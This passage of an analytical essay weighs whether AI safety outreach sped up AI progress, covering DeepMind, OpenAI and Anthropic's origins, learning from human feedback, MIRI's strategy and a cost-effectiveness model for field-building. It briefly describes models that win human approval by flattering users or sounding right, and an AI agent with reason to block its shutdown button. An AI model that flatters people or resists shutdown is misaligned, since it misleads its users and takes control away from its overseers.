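The accounts are compatible if the party was connected with the summit, as seems likely. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, gives Yudkowsky a larger part, crediting him with influencing Thiel's early investments in AI, inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and helping to connect the company with Thiel. It is therefore reasonably well documented that people around the summit helped DeepMind get its first funding.

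It is less clear that DeepMind needed them. Hassabis said he had been preparing for the meeting with Thiel for a year, so he would presumably have looked for another introduction if he had missed this one. On the other hand, few investors were interested, so a sympathetic one mattered a lot. *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), a post on an investing blog, describes venture capitalists turning the company down, with Elon Musk among the few early exceptions. Thiel had hardly ever invested outside Silicon Valley and, according to Hassabis, had to be convinced that London made sense.

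People sometimes exaggerate how much of the money came from the safety community. In a forum exchange headed *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, someone who is evidently Tallinn called that description moderately misleading. His fund had missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company.

The summits were as much about the promise of advanced AI as about its dangers, and Hagey notes that Yudkowsky had originally wanted to bring the singularity about sooner. An investor might have found the promise exciting and paid little attention to the warning. If so, DeepMind is better evidence about the effects of futurist enthusiasm than about those of a modern safety workshop, which is more likely to open with a session on lie detectors. The promise and the warning are hard to separate completely, because warning that AI could cause a catastrophe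 involves arguing that it could become very powerful.

### Safety as a reason to start a company

Fear of what others would do with AI was one explicit reason for founding OpenAI. In a May 2015 email to Musk, made public during their later lawsuit, Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before for more than $500 million. In December 2015, Musk and Altman started OpenAI with Sutskever and others as a non-profit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit.

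Safety outreach had reached several of the founders by then. Musk had paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's grants after the Puerto Rico conference, which Sutskever also attended. In *How Thiel, Altman, and Yudkowsky Scripted a Self-Fulfilling Intelligence*, a blog post listing claims from Hagey's article, McGill (2025) adds that Greg Brockman, another founder, had run a reading group on LessWrong at his previous company. This claim is second-hand, and running the group doesn't mean Brockman agreed with what it read. Hagey also gives weight to conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress. Even without any concern about safety, rivalry and commercial excitement could have led to a similar company.

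OpenAI also drew money away from the AI safety field, which had helped to inspire it. In 2016 Karnofsky noted that Musk was now focusing his time, and a lot of his funding, on OpenAI. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size who was interested in the risks of AI. He still thought OpenAI was helping to reduce those risks, which shows how hard it was then to predict the laboratory's effect.

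Anthropic is the clearest case, because its founders, who had left OpenAI, gave safety as their reason for starting the company. Amodei believed that a careful company at the frontier could develop safety methods for everyone to use, set an example and give the public better information about the risks, and that AI would therefore be less dangerous overall than it would be without Anthropic. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut, and much of that money will presumably pay for larger models.

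Whether Anthropic has reduced the risk depends on what its rivals would have done without it. Its supporters can point to the training delay and to practices that other companies copied. Its critics can reply that a third strong American laboratory makes it harder for any of the three to slow down, and that three safety-minded groups of founders helped create the race that "Pacing the Frontier" describes.

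### How much later would the laboratories have appeared?

The idea of building very capable AI predates this outreach, and other events also encouraged people to pursue it. In 2012 a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and technology companies began competing to hire the few people who knew how to train one. Google already had a deep-learning team, and Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013. With so much money and interest, somebody would probably have started an ambitious independent laboratory within a few years even if Hassabis had never met Thiel, though it might have had less talented founders or less interest in safety.

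The origins of the three laboratories were linked, however. OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind and Google, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. If DeepMind had started two years later, the other two might also have started later, or might never have existed in a recognisable form.

A rough way to express the effect is to multiply three quantities. Let $q$ be the probability that a laboratory would have started later without the outreach, $D$ the length of that delay, and $w$ the share of the delay that would have carried over to the whole field. The expected acceleration is

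$$A = q \times D \times w$$

Suppose there was only a 10% chance that the summit brought DeepMind forward, that it did so by one year, and that the field as a whole gained a tenth of that time. All three figures are invented and meant to be cautious. The expected acceleration is still

$$0.1 \times 365 \times 0.1 \approx 3.7 \text{ days}$$

which is slightly more than the AI Futures Project's median estimate for Anthropic's training delay. With a 50% chance, a two-year head start and a quarter of it carrying over, the answer would be three months. Someone who thinks $w$ is close to zero, because the speed of AI has depended mostly on cheaper computing, would get an answer of hours.

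### Learning from human feedback

A capability externality is a gain in AI capabilities that is a by-product of safety work or outreach. The most debated example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which safety researchers helped develop and companies now use to train chatbots.

The method has three steps. First, a model produces two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one. Second, after collecting many such choices, engineers train a separate reward model to predict them. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the usual assumption is that if answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

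$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are each preferred half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher than another is preferred about 73% of the time. The engineers then train the original model by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, since otherwise it may learn to produce nonsense that happens to score highly.

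Learning from human feedback appealed to alignment researchers because people can often recognise what they want without being able to define it. The first argument in Gates's interviews is based on this difficulty. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Legg, Amodei and two colleagues taught a simulated figure to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. Writing a formula for a good backflip would have been much harder.

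The method worked very well for language models. A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question by writing more questions, because questions often come in lists. Training with human feedback teaches it to answer the question instead. In early 2022 OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained this way. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with much the same method, that November.

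The same work made models better at doing what people ask and far easier to sell. Its well-known weakness as a safety method is that it rewards answers people like. A model can score well by flattering its users or merely sounding right, and the problem will probably get worse as models begin to do work that people cannot check.

### The case against human feedback, and Christiano's defence

Critics argue that ChatGPT would have arrived much later without OpenAI's alignment researchers. Its success pushed Google to compete harder and brought many billions of dollars into AI. On this view, a few safety researchers sped up the AI race more than a much larger number of ordinary engineers could have. Some critics expect interpretability research to speed it up too, if understanding what goes on inside models helps engineers design better ones.

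The critics advise checking each project for its effect on general capabilities. Truthfulness, for example, combines three goals: having correct beliefs, reporting them with the right degree of confidence, and saying what one believes. The first is a capability, and a model that excelled at it would be useful for almost any research, including AI research. The other two are safety goals, so a safety researcher can work on those and leave the first to others. By the same reasoning, training an image classifier to resist attacks is a good safety project because it tends to lower the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images.

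Christiano answered these arguments in a forum discussion after ChatGPT's release. His first point was that unreliable or dishonest models are a commercial problem as well as a safety problem, so nearly any real improvement will make somebody's product more valuable. A rule against such side effects would rule out most of the useful work. He also objected to judging projects by the ratio of safety to capabilities, and preferred to subtract the harm from the benefit:

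$$\text{value} = S - X \times C$$

Here $S$ is the progress on safety, $C$ is the acceleration of AI, and $X$ is how much harm a unit of acceleration does. A project with one unit of safety progress and no acceleration has an infinitely good ratio. Compare it with a project that has ten units of safety progress and one of acceleration. The second is worth more whenever

$$10 - X > 1$$

that is, whenever a unit of acceleration does less than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety progress does good. The critics could accept the formula and still think $X$ is larger than that, but they would have to say why.

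Christiano also thought ChatGPT got so much attention because OpenAI made it free for anyone to try. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant much earlier and used it for research without publicity, although its staff believed demonstrations would help it raise money. Christiano therefore thought critics should object to laboratories deliberately creating hype, not to the research that makes the product work.

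This is a good argument for blaming the release more than the research, but it only partly answers the criticism. Once a method is public, its inventor can't control who uses it or how much publicity they give it. Safety researchers at a company that wants to sell products should expect it to use their work commercially. The defence is stronger if the method would soon have appeared anyway, and some evidence suggests that it would have. In 2021, before OpenAI described InstructGPT, Google researchers published a different way of training language models to follow instructions. Christiano also considered human feedback a very simple idea, which makes it more likely that somebody else would have tried it. However, everyone in the field has a reason to believe that a rival would have made the same advance within months, because this belief lets them carry on with their own research.

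Christiano was much less forgiving of deliberate acceleration. He thought that if safety-minded people had sped up AI, they had done so almost entirely by showing sooner that spending more money on larger models would work, especially through OpenAI's training of GPT-3. OpenAI and Anthropic's argument that safety researchers need to study the most capable models did not persuade him, since much of that work could wait until such models existed anyway. If he is right, the main unintended effect of outreach came from the laboratories it helped to inspire, and human feedback contributed less.

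### Under 1%, and what the estimate assumes

Christiano also roughly estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about side effects on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. He reasoned that adding 10% more people to capabilities research would speed it up by perhaps 3%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers would add less because they are not trying to speed up progress.

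It is possible to work out how much less he had in mind. Suppose that the speed of progress is proportional to the number of researchers raised to some power $\alpha$. For 10% more people to give 3% more speed,

$$1.1^{\alpha} = 1.03, \quad \text{so } \alpha \approx 0.31$$

Now let each safety researcher contribute a fraction $k$ of what a capabilities researcher contributes. The total effect stays below 1% if

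$$(1 + 0.1k)^{0.31} < 1.01, \quad \text{so } k < 0.33$$

The estimate therefore holds if the average safety researcher advances capabilities less than a third as much as someone who is trying to advance them. That seems easy to accept for most safety work. But if adding researchers had no diminishing returns ($\alpha = 1$), the same value of $k$ would give an acceleration of about 3%.

The larger problem is that an average can hide one very influential project. Most safety papers probably have no effect on capabilities, while human feedback helped to create a new industry. The calculation also counts only researchers' labour. If a safety technique makes a product popular, investors pay for more computing power and staff, which $k$ does not include. Christiano presented the number as a rough argument that people should check against the facts of each case. The number gives an ordinary safety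 researcher a good reason not to worry much about side effects, but it is a weak reason to dismiss the criticism of ChatGPT.

Even a 1% speed-up would mean that progress that would have taken ten years takes about 36 days less, which is more than ten times the estimated effect of Anthropic's training delay.

### Finding the net direction

A comparison in days is incomplete, because a day is probably more valuable in some years than in others. Mowshowitz quotes one commenter who thinks that a year's pause in 2019, when GPT-2 came out, would have changed nothing, but that six extra months now might be decisive because AI agents have made the best alignment researchers so much faster. If a day of delay in 2027 is worth twenty days in 2010, the three days from the training delay would outweigh a month of acceleration when DeepMind was founded. Anyone adding the effects together has to decide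 how much to weight each year, and people who choose different weights can reach different answers even if they agree on every historical fact.

Better records would settle some of the facts. DeepMind's early correspondence could show which other investors Hassabis approached in 2010 and how close any came to agreeing. If two were ready to invest, the introduction at the summit probably saved a few months at most. For human feedback, historians could find out which groups without links to the safety community were working on similar methods, and how far they had got by the time ChatGPT came out.

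Organisers of present-day outreach could find out where participants work afterwards. Arkose asked whether its calls had sped up people's involvement in AI safety, but the answers wouldn't identify someone who found the conversation exciting and joined a team that trains larger models. Comparing a workshop's attendees with rejected applicants would reveal such cases, provided the organisers recorded capabilities jobs as carefully as safety jobs. Organisers don't currently know how many extra people a workshop moves into either kind of work, and if they did, they would still have to judge how much each job mattered.

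The training delay will be easier to assess. If Anthropic published the standard it wanted to meet before pretraining, outsiders could see in January whether the company had met that standard or simply resumed on schedule. Release dates over the following year would show whether OpenAI and Google used the time to pull ahead or delayed their own models. If rivals copied the delay, it could postpone dangerous capabilities by far more than three days, but if Anthropic lost its place at the frontier because of it, other companies would be less willing to try one.

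## Spending on outreach or on technical research

An AI safety organisation can pay for safety research directly, or it can try to get researchers employed elsewhere to do more of it. MIRI has faced this choice for longer than most and has changed its mind more than once. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a model that compares the two options in the same units. Outreach to professionals scores much higher in the model, but most of the model's figures are guesses.

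### How MIRI divided its effort

In early 2013, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI decided to do much less public outreach and concentrate on mathematical research. It said it wasn't clear that more outreach would achieve much, and that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge were starting to do the same work with more prestige than MIRI could match. The unsuccessful talks of 2013 can hardly have prompted a decision made so early in the year.

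Mathematical research was also cheap to try. MIRI's first research workshop, in November 2012, had only four participants and led to a new probabilistic logic. MIRI expected further workshops to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000 each. Research on strategy was harder to commission, because few people knew enough to contribute and much of the earlier thinking had been shared only in conversation.

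On 12 October 2016, MIRI (2016) answered a question from the public about how the shift had worked out. It estimated by eye that it did about six hours of research for every hour of outreach, which would make outreach about 14% of the combined time. MIRI had hired six researchers in 2014 and 2015, so outreach was shrinking as a share of its work, though the hours spent on it were probably rising. Staff now spent more time talking to AI groups about possible collaborations and less time talking to futurists and intellectuals in general. They thought safety researchers at OpenAI, Google and Berkeley were often better placed than MIRI to approach sceptics.

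During 2023 MIRI moved policy and communications ahead of research. It had begun a large, engineering-heavy research programme in 2017, but by December 2020 its leaders judged that the programme had largely failed. GPT-4 then made some of the staff more pessimistic about how much time was left, while the public and politicians took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected.

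MIRI (2024) now wants to persuade governments to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. Its main audience is policymakers and their staff, followed by the people who advise them and the general public. It would like to reach recognised AI experts, but it doesn't expect to convince a large majority of them and doesn't think it has to. It still talks to very technical people, partly because they are its strongest advocates and partly because only they can hold its arguments to a high standard.

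One MIRI researcher, in a recorded dissent, thought research was still what MIRI did best, and expected more from influencing decision-makers at the laboratories and building a scientific consensus than from regulation over the next one to three years. This is an argument for outreach to researchers, which MIRI was moving away from.

MIRI's history is a poor guide to which kind of spending works better, because nobody knows what it would have achieved by choosing differently. Its reasons are more useful, because they show that both of its decisions depended on how much an extra hour of work would add at the time. It turned to research in 2013 when other groups were taking over outreach, and turned away from it in 2023 when it had lost confidence in its research.

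### The October 2013 conversation

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three critics of MIRI's strategy: Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell; Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Amodei, a postdoc in biophysics who now heads Anthropic. The edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, is 62 pages long.

Steinhardt pointed out that technical work and outreach can partly replace each other. With more technical work on safety, developers can add it later in a system's development. Designing for safety from the beginning makes the technical problem smaller, but "at the cost of much more outreach", because somebody has to persuade developers to do it. A safety method that works on a finished system is easier to spread because its inventors don't have to change how anyone designs AI.

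Yudkowsky doubted that such a method was possible for very powerful systems. He could imagine using parts of an existing AI in a safe design, but not adding safety to the whole system afterwards. He had also never had much hope of handing a set of results to a project that was about to destroy the world. The project would have needed the right level of concern from the start. Yudkowsky thought the field was so far from that level that MIRI should gather people to do the work itself, even though the need for early concern would seem to call for a great deal of outreach.

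Learning from human feedback later gave Steinhardt's idea some support, because engineers add it late in development and companies adopted it without much persuasion. This evidence doesn't settle the disagreement, because Yudkowsky was worried about systems far more capable than today's chatbots.

MIRI also published an agreed summary of the disagreements. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety and do something useful, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. In the discussion, Amodei said that NASA takes the small risk from asteroids seriously, and that a US defence research agency had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. Yudkowsky replied that governments could just about understand biotechnology but not AI, and that the Foresight Institute, which worked on nanotechnology, had tried to engage academics and failed.

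Both sides were partly right. By 2022 most surveyed researchers wanted safety prioritised more, but very few conference papers were about it. Getting researchers to agree was easier than Yudkowsky expected, but useful action took much longer than Karnofsky and Amodei's optimism implied.

They also disagreed about how precisely MIRI had to state a problem before academics could work on it. Amodei and Steinhardt thought a clear description in English was enough, because academics know how to turn a problem they understand into mathematics. Yudkowsky expected to have to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before he could hand it to them. Steinhardt agreed that solving that much first would attract more people, because they could get a paper with little work.

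Yudkowsky and Steinhardt tried an example on the spot. Yudkowsky asked for an AI that modifies itself but keeps its shutdown button working. Steinhardt suggested a program that reads a 0 or a 1 every thousand steps and stops if it ever reads a 1. Yudkowsky found this uninteresting because he was worried about an agent with goals, which would have a reason to block the button. He had similar objections to Steinhardt's next versions. So a capable computer scientist could hear the problem in English and formalise the wrong thing, as Yudkowsky feared. But Steinhardt also learned what was wrong within minutes, even though Yudkowsky hadn't solved any of the problem.

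Three years later, Amodei and Steinhardt tested their view with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which explained its five problems mostly in plain English, and other researchers took up some of them. But those problems were close to ordinary machine learning. If a problem is as unfamiliar as the shutdown button, an organisation may have to pay for a lot of research before outreach about it can work, in which case it can't choose outreach instead of research.

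### A common unit for both

*Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), a model built for the Center for AI Safety, compares three events at NeurIPS 2022 (the safety social, the safety workshop and the Trojan Detection Challenge) with paying someone to do research. It measures their benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work, at peak productivity and starting now, by a research scientist of average ability who studies adversarial robustness.

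For each participant, the model multiplies seven quantities and adds up the result over 60 years:

$$\text{QARYs} = \int_0^{60} h(t)\; e\; a\; r(t)\; p(t)\; d(t)\; s(t)\; dt$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ | Research labour | 1 for a year of 2,000 hours |
| $e$ | Seniority ("scientist-equivalence") | Scientist 1, professor 10, engineer or doctoral student 0.1 |
| $a$ | Ability | 1 for the average ML researcher |
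| $r$ | Relevance of the topic to safety | Robustness 1, Trojans 10, many other topics 0 or 0.1 |
| $p$ | Productivity | Share of the person's career peak |
| $d$ | Time discount | Falls by 20% a year |
| $s$ | Staying in the field | Probability that the person still works in AI |

A doctoral student's seniority rises to an average of about 0.67 after graduation, because some students become scientists or professors. A programme's benefit is the participants' total with the programme minus their total without it.

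The model's simplest example is an imaginary programme that spends $100,000 on 100 researchers. Everyone is a scientist of average ability who works at full productivity for 60 years. Without the programme, nobody does anything relevant to safety. With it, each person has a 1% chance of working on robustness, so each contributes

$$60 \times 0.01 = 0.6 \text{ QARYs}$$

That makes 60 QARYs for $100,000, or 600 per $1 million. This example ignores the time discount. At 20% a year, 60 years of steady work are worth about 4.5 years of work today, so the figure falls to about 45 per $1 million.

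The next table shows how the estimates for the real events change as the model adds its assumptions. The first row uses each event's cost and attendance but keeps the 0.6 QARYs per person from the simple example. All figures are in QARYs per $1 million.

| Assumptions included | Social | Workshop | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 34,000 | 3,100 | 1,800 |
| Seniority | 77,000 | 6,500 | 690 |
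| Relevance of research topics | 394,000 | 47,000 | 5,500 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and time discount | 29,000 | 3,300 | 390 |

Adjusting for seniority raises the estimates for the social and the workshop, because many professors attended them, and lowers the estimate for the prize, because many of its contestants were engineers. The last step divides all three estimates by about 14, almost entirely because of the discount.

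For comparison, the model includes a talented scientist funded for one year and a doctoral student funded for five. The model assumes both are ten times as able as the average ML researcher. The funding moves them from a topic with a relevance of 0 to research on Trojans, which has a relevance of 10, and the effect lasts only as long as the funding.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
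|---|---|---|---|
| Social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Scientist, one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Doctoral student, five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The scientist would produce 100 QARYs (10 for ability times 10 for relevance) before small deductions for time and productivity, which reduce the total to 84. The student produces far fewer because, in the model, an hour of a student's work counts for a tenth of a scientist's, and productivity halfway through a doctorate is about half its peak.

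Outreach comes out ahead in the model mainly because it costs little per person. The cost per participant was about $15 for the social, $200 for the workshop and $300 for the prize. The model leaves out the cost of the research that follows, because universities and companies continue to pay the participants' salaries. That is reasonable for a professor who changes topic, but someone who leaves a job to work at a safety non-profit will need a salary from the safety field's donors.

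The result doesn't extend to all field-building. When the center applied the same framework to four programmes for students, three did worse than the funded scientist. It got 340 QARYs per $1 million for undergraduate research stipends, 140 for a university student group, 19 for a summer course in ML safety and 4.7 for the Atlas Fellowship, a secondary-school programme that also had other aims.

### How wrong the model would have to be

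The estimates for all three NeurIPS events depend on an assumption about how far people's research topics move afterwards. If the benefits are proportional to that movement, the model would have to overstate it by a factor of about 170 for the scientist to outperform the social (29,000 divided by 170), 19 for the workshop and 2.3 for the prize. The prize figure is approximate because some of the prize's benefit comes from work on the contest itself.

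These ratios are easier to judge as numbers of people who change topic. Suppose that each of them moves permanently from irrelevant work to work on Trojans and is as senior as the average participant. One such person at the social is then worth about 95 QARYs (10 for relevance × 2.2 for seniority × 4.3 for discounted years). Dividing each event's benefit by the value of one person gives the following rough figures.

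| Event | Approximate participants | Permanent changes of topic the model assumes | Changes needed to match the scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 300 | 1 to 2 | 1 in every 100 socials |
| Workshop | 570 | 4 | 1 in every 5 workshops |
| Prize | 200 | 1 to 2 | 2 in every 3 contests |

In these terms, the result for the social is more believable than it first looks. A safety event with 300 researchers could quite plausibly change one person's direction more often than once in a hundred events. If that person is a doctoral student with three years to go, the figure would have to be about once in twenty events, which is still a modest requirement. The result for the prize is more fragile, because a difference of one person could reverse it.

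Nobody measured any of these changes. For the prize, the model assumes that scientists, professors and students were equally likely to be working on Trojans or on topics with a relevance of 0.1, which gives an average relevance of 5.05. It then moves 2% of the less relevant research to Trojans, which raises the average to 5.15. The 2% came from asking people with experience of the programmes what they believed and adjusting their answers to be consistent with one another. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* calls this "not a robust method" and describes most of its assumptions as guesses made after a short moment of thought. The programmes were also the center's own, so its staff and advisers had reason to be hopeful.

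One reader examined the code for the social and found that it raised attendees' average relevance by about 25%, from 0.206 to 0.257. The reader was surprised that one party could be worth half a research year per guest. Another reader could not work out where the practitioners' beliefs came from. The center replied that it would rather survey participants before and after, and that better methods might well give different values. But with only four changes expected among 570 people, it would be hard to separate the workshop's effect from the general growth of the field, even with a good survey.

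The relevance scores are judgements too. The model includes a hypothetical prize for research on power aversion, which aims to stop AI systems from seeking power. The prize has a slightly smaller budget than the Trojan contest and moves the same share of research, but it scores 9,900 per $1 million instead of 390, almost entirely because the center rates the topic as ten times more relevant than Trojans. According to the model's own discussion, switching between two plausible views about relevance could change a result more than a thousandfold. That is enough to reverse any comparison between an event that leads people to one topic and a scientist who works on another.

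The figures for the scientist are no more certain. A scientist of average ability would produce only about 17 QARYs per $1 million. But if the talented scientist cost less than about $215,000 a year instead of $500,000, hiring them would produce more QARYs per dollar than the prize, even under the same assumptions about outreach.

Errors in the model's assumptions also multiply. One assumption is that the change in people's research lasts, but after a social or a workshop it might well fade. With a 20% annual discount, a change that lasts one year is worth only a fifth of one that lasts a whole career. If the workshop's effect lasted only a year and was also a fifth of the size the center assumed, the estimate of its benefit would be 25 times too high, and the scientist would be the better use of money. With the same two errors, the social would still be almost seven times better than the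 scientist.

### Harm in the model

The model leaves out harm almost completely. It assigns research that speeds up AI without making it safer a relevance of zero, the same as research with no effect. It also counts no harm from a participant who leaves hostile to safety and gives safety papers bad reviews, unless their own research becomes less relevant.

Nothing in the mathematics prevents a negative score. In the simple example, one participant in a hundred moves to robustness research. If one in a thousand instead joined a team training larger models, and a year of that work did ten times as much harm as a year of robustness research does good, the expected benefit would be

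$$0.01 \times 1 - 0.001 \times 10 = 0$$

Negative scores would apply to the funded scientist too, since technical research can advance capabilities. But the funder can read one scientist's project plan, while the organisers of a social don't know what 300 guests will do next. Even with negative scores, the formula would leave out the largest side effects people have attributed to outreach, such as helping to inspire a new frontier laboratory, because it counts research hours and not the investment a company attracts. It also doesn't count influence on policy.

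### Why nobody can spend a million dollars on socials

Stating a result per $1 million suggests that someone could spend that much on socials. At $5,200 each, $1 million would pay for about 190. If NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each held one a year, holding them all would take more than 60 years, and many of the same people would attend repeatedly. The social was cheap because the conference had already brought thousands of researchers to one city.

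Workshops and prizes can absorb more money, but with diminishing returns. The model also includes a version of the workshop with $75,000 less in prizes. It costs $35,000 and produces 250 QARYs, compared with 360 for the full version. The extra $75,000 therefore buys 110 QARYs, a rate of

$$\frac{110}{0.075} \approx 1{,}470 \text{ per \$1 million}$$

This is less than half the workshop's average of 3,300, but well above the scientist's 170. The model's curves for larger budgets are based partly on intuition, and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* advises treating them with scepticism.

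A sensible organisation would hold a social at every major conference, because the cost is trivial, and then decide how to spend the rest of its budget. The social's enormous score is almost irrelevant to that second decision, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a reason for a funder to move $10 million from research to outreach.

It may also be better to count researchers' time than money, because the people who can organise a good safety workshop are often safety researchers themselves. In the model, the talented scientist produces 84 QARYs in a 2,000-hour year, or about 0.04 an hour. If eight such people each gave 100 hours to a workshop, they would lose about 34 QARYs of their own research. The workshop's claimed benefit of 360 QARYs is only about 11 times that, so a smaller error than the 19-fold one could reverse the result, even without counting the money spent on prizes.

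### Whether a field has time to grow

Direct research produces something this year, while a new researcher has to learn the subject, find a project and probably finish existing work first. Suppose a sum of money can buy one year of research now or recruit $n$ extra researchers who start after $L$ years. If safety research can affect the outcome only for the next $T$ years, recruitment produces more research when

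$$n(T - L) > 1$$

The less time someone thinks remains, the stronger the case for paying people who can already do the work. Suppose the same money could either fund one year of research directly or recruit half a researcher on average, after a two-year delay. With ten years left, recruitment would produce four years of research. With three years left it would produce six months, and with less than two it would produce nothing.

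The center also favors early research, applying a 20% discount rate because new subfields tend to grow exponentially and people who arrive early have a large influence on what follows. It argues that if mechanistic interpretability had started a year sooner, the field might now have 20% more researchers. It also considers a 30% rate plausible and says shorter timelines would raise the rate. Others think the most valuable safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts, so later work could be worth more.

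The choice of discount rate makes a big difference over a long delay. If research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, one year of research today is worth about six years of research done eight years from now, roughly when a third-year undergraduate would finish a doctorate. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, one year today is worth less than three months of research done eight years from now.

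The discount reduces the benefit of outreach to working researchers much less, because in the model their research starts to change at once. Even a two-year delay would reduce the benefit by only 36%, and the workshop would still score about 2,100 per $1 million. An eight-year delay reduces the benefit by 83%. Short timelines are therefore a much stronger argument against teaching undergraduates than against talking to professors. They don't overturn the model's unfavourable result for the funded scientist unless the assumed changes in topic are also far too large.

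The QARY measures hours of human work, but progress since 2023 means that AI systems now write most of the code at a company like Anthropic, so a funder can also buy an existing researcher more computing power. This makes direct research quicker to expand, as long as there are enough people with good judgement to guide it. Newcomers who can use the same systems may also become productive sooner, which would shorten $L$.

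MIRI responded to short timelines by turning to governments rather than to research or recruitment. In late 2023, most of its researchers answered a poll about when human-level AI would arrive, and the median answer was in nine years. MIRI thought technical research was unlikely to succeed in that time, and it hoped to gain more time through governments. If it succeeded, $T$ would rise, and both research and recruitment would be worth more.

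### Where the money goes

No funder appears to publish how much it spends on outreach to ML researchers. The available totals usually combine this outreach with courses, fellowships and other field-building, and sometimes with research.

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder. Manifund, a grants platform, reports that Coefficient Giving's AI fund lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million for 2025. Coefficient Giving itself reports spending $351 million that year on technical safety, security and field-building. Its capacity-building team spent more than $150 million in 2025. If all of that falls within the $351 million, field-building received about 43% of the total or more, but the two figures may not cover the same grants.

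The other large funders are growing quickly too. The table combines Manifund's figures with those in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which covers the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI fund | $324.3 million listed | $240.6 million listed so far |
| Longview, which advises donors | Over $60 million | About $177 million by June |
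| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $34 million, 86% of it for AI | $20 to $40 million planned |
| Macroscopic Ventures | – | $100 million planned |

The totals are not strictly comparable, since some are plans and some may include causes other than AI. The public lists are also incomplete. Coefficient Giving's 2026 figure leaves out a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. The Resolution grant is about as much as the capacity-building team spent in 2025. A couple of grants this large can change the balance between research and field-building for a year.

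Some of the money can't be divided between outreach and research. FAR.AI obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025, which *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes as money for both research and field-building. The division may not mean much for FAR.AI anyway, because its researchers present their own experiments at the workshops it organises.

### What is in short supply

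These sums suggest that the field is not short of money, though a small project such as Arkose can still fail for lack of it. In August 2026 EA Funds, which makes small grants, announced a new fund for AI projects and argued that the main shortage is of organisations able to use the money. It sees plenty of programmes for finding and training people but far fewer for starting organisations, and thinks good founders are hard to find. It expects the problem to get worse, citing Nan Ransohoff's estimate that new AI fortunes could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give.

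EA Funds had an interest in saying this, because it was asking for donations and offers early grants to new organisations. But its account fits the heavy competition for places at MATS and for the jobs Arkose recommended. When places are that scarce, funding another one does more than persuading another ordinary candidate to apply.

Each newcomer to the field needs a supervisor as well as a salary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 supervisors can each take four newcomers, and 1,000 people apply. Another 100 applicants would let the supervisors be choosier, but the number of newcomers would stay at 400. Ten more supervisors would raise it to 440. Professors can supervise students and usually already have a salary, so persuading one to switch to safety research eases the shortage of supervisors instead of adding another applicant.

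This gives some support to the center's decision to count a professor's hour as ten times a scientist's, though the figure of ten is also a guess. It also suggests that organisations should care more about whom they invite than how many. Ten senior researchers with their own laboratories may be worth more to the field than several hundred students, even though they are harder to persuade and the students would make the event look more successful. A funder could help by offering professors who want to move into safety research enough money for their first two or three safety students. The same grant would then pay for both outreach and technical research.
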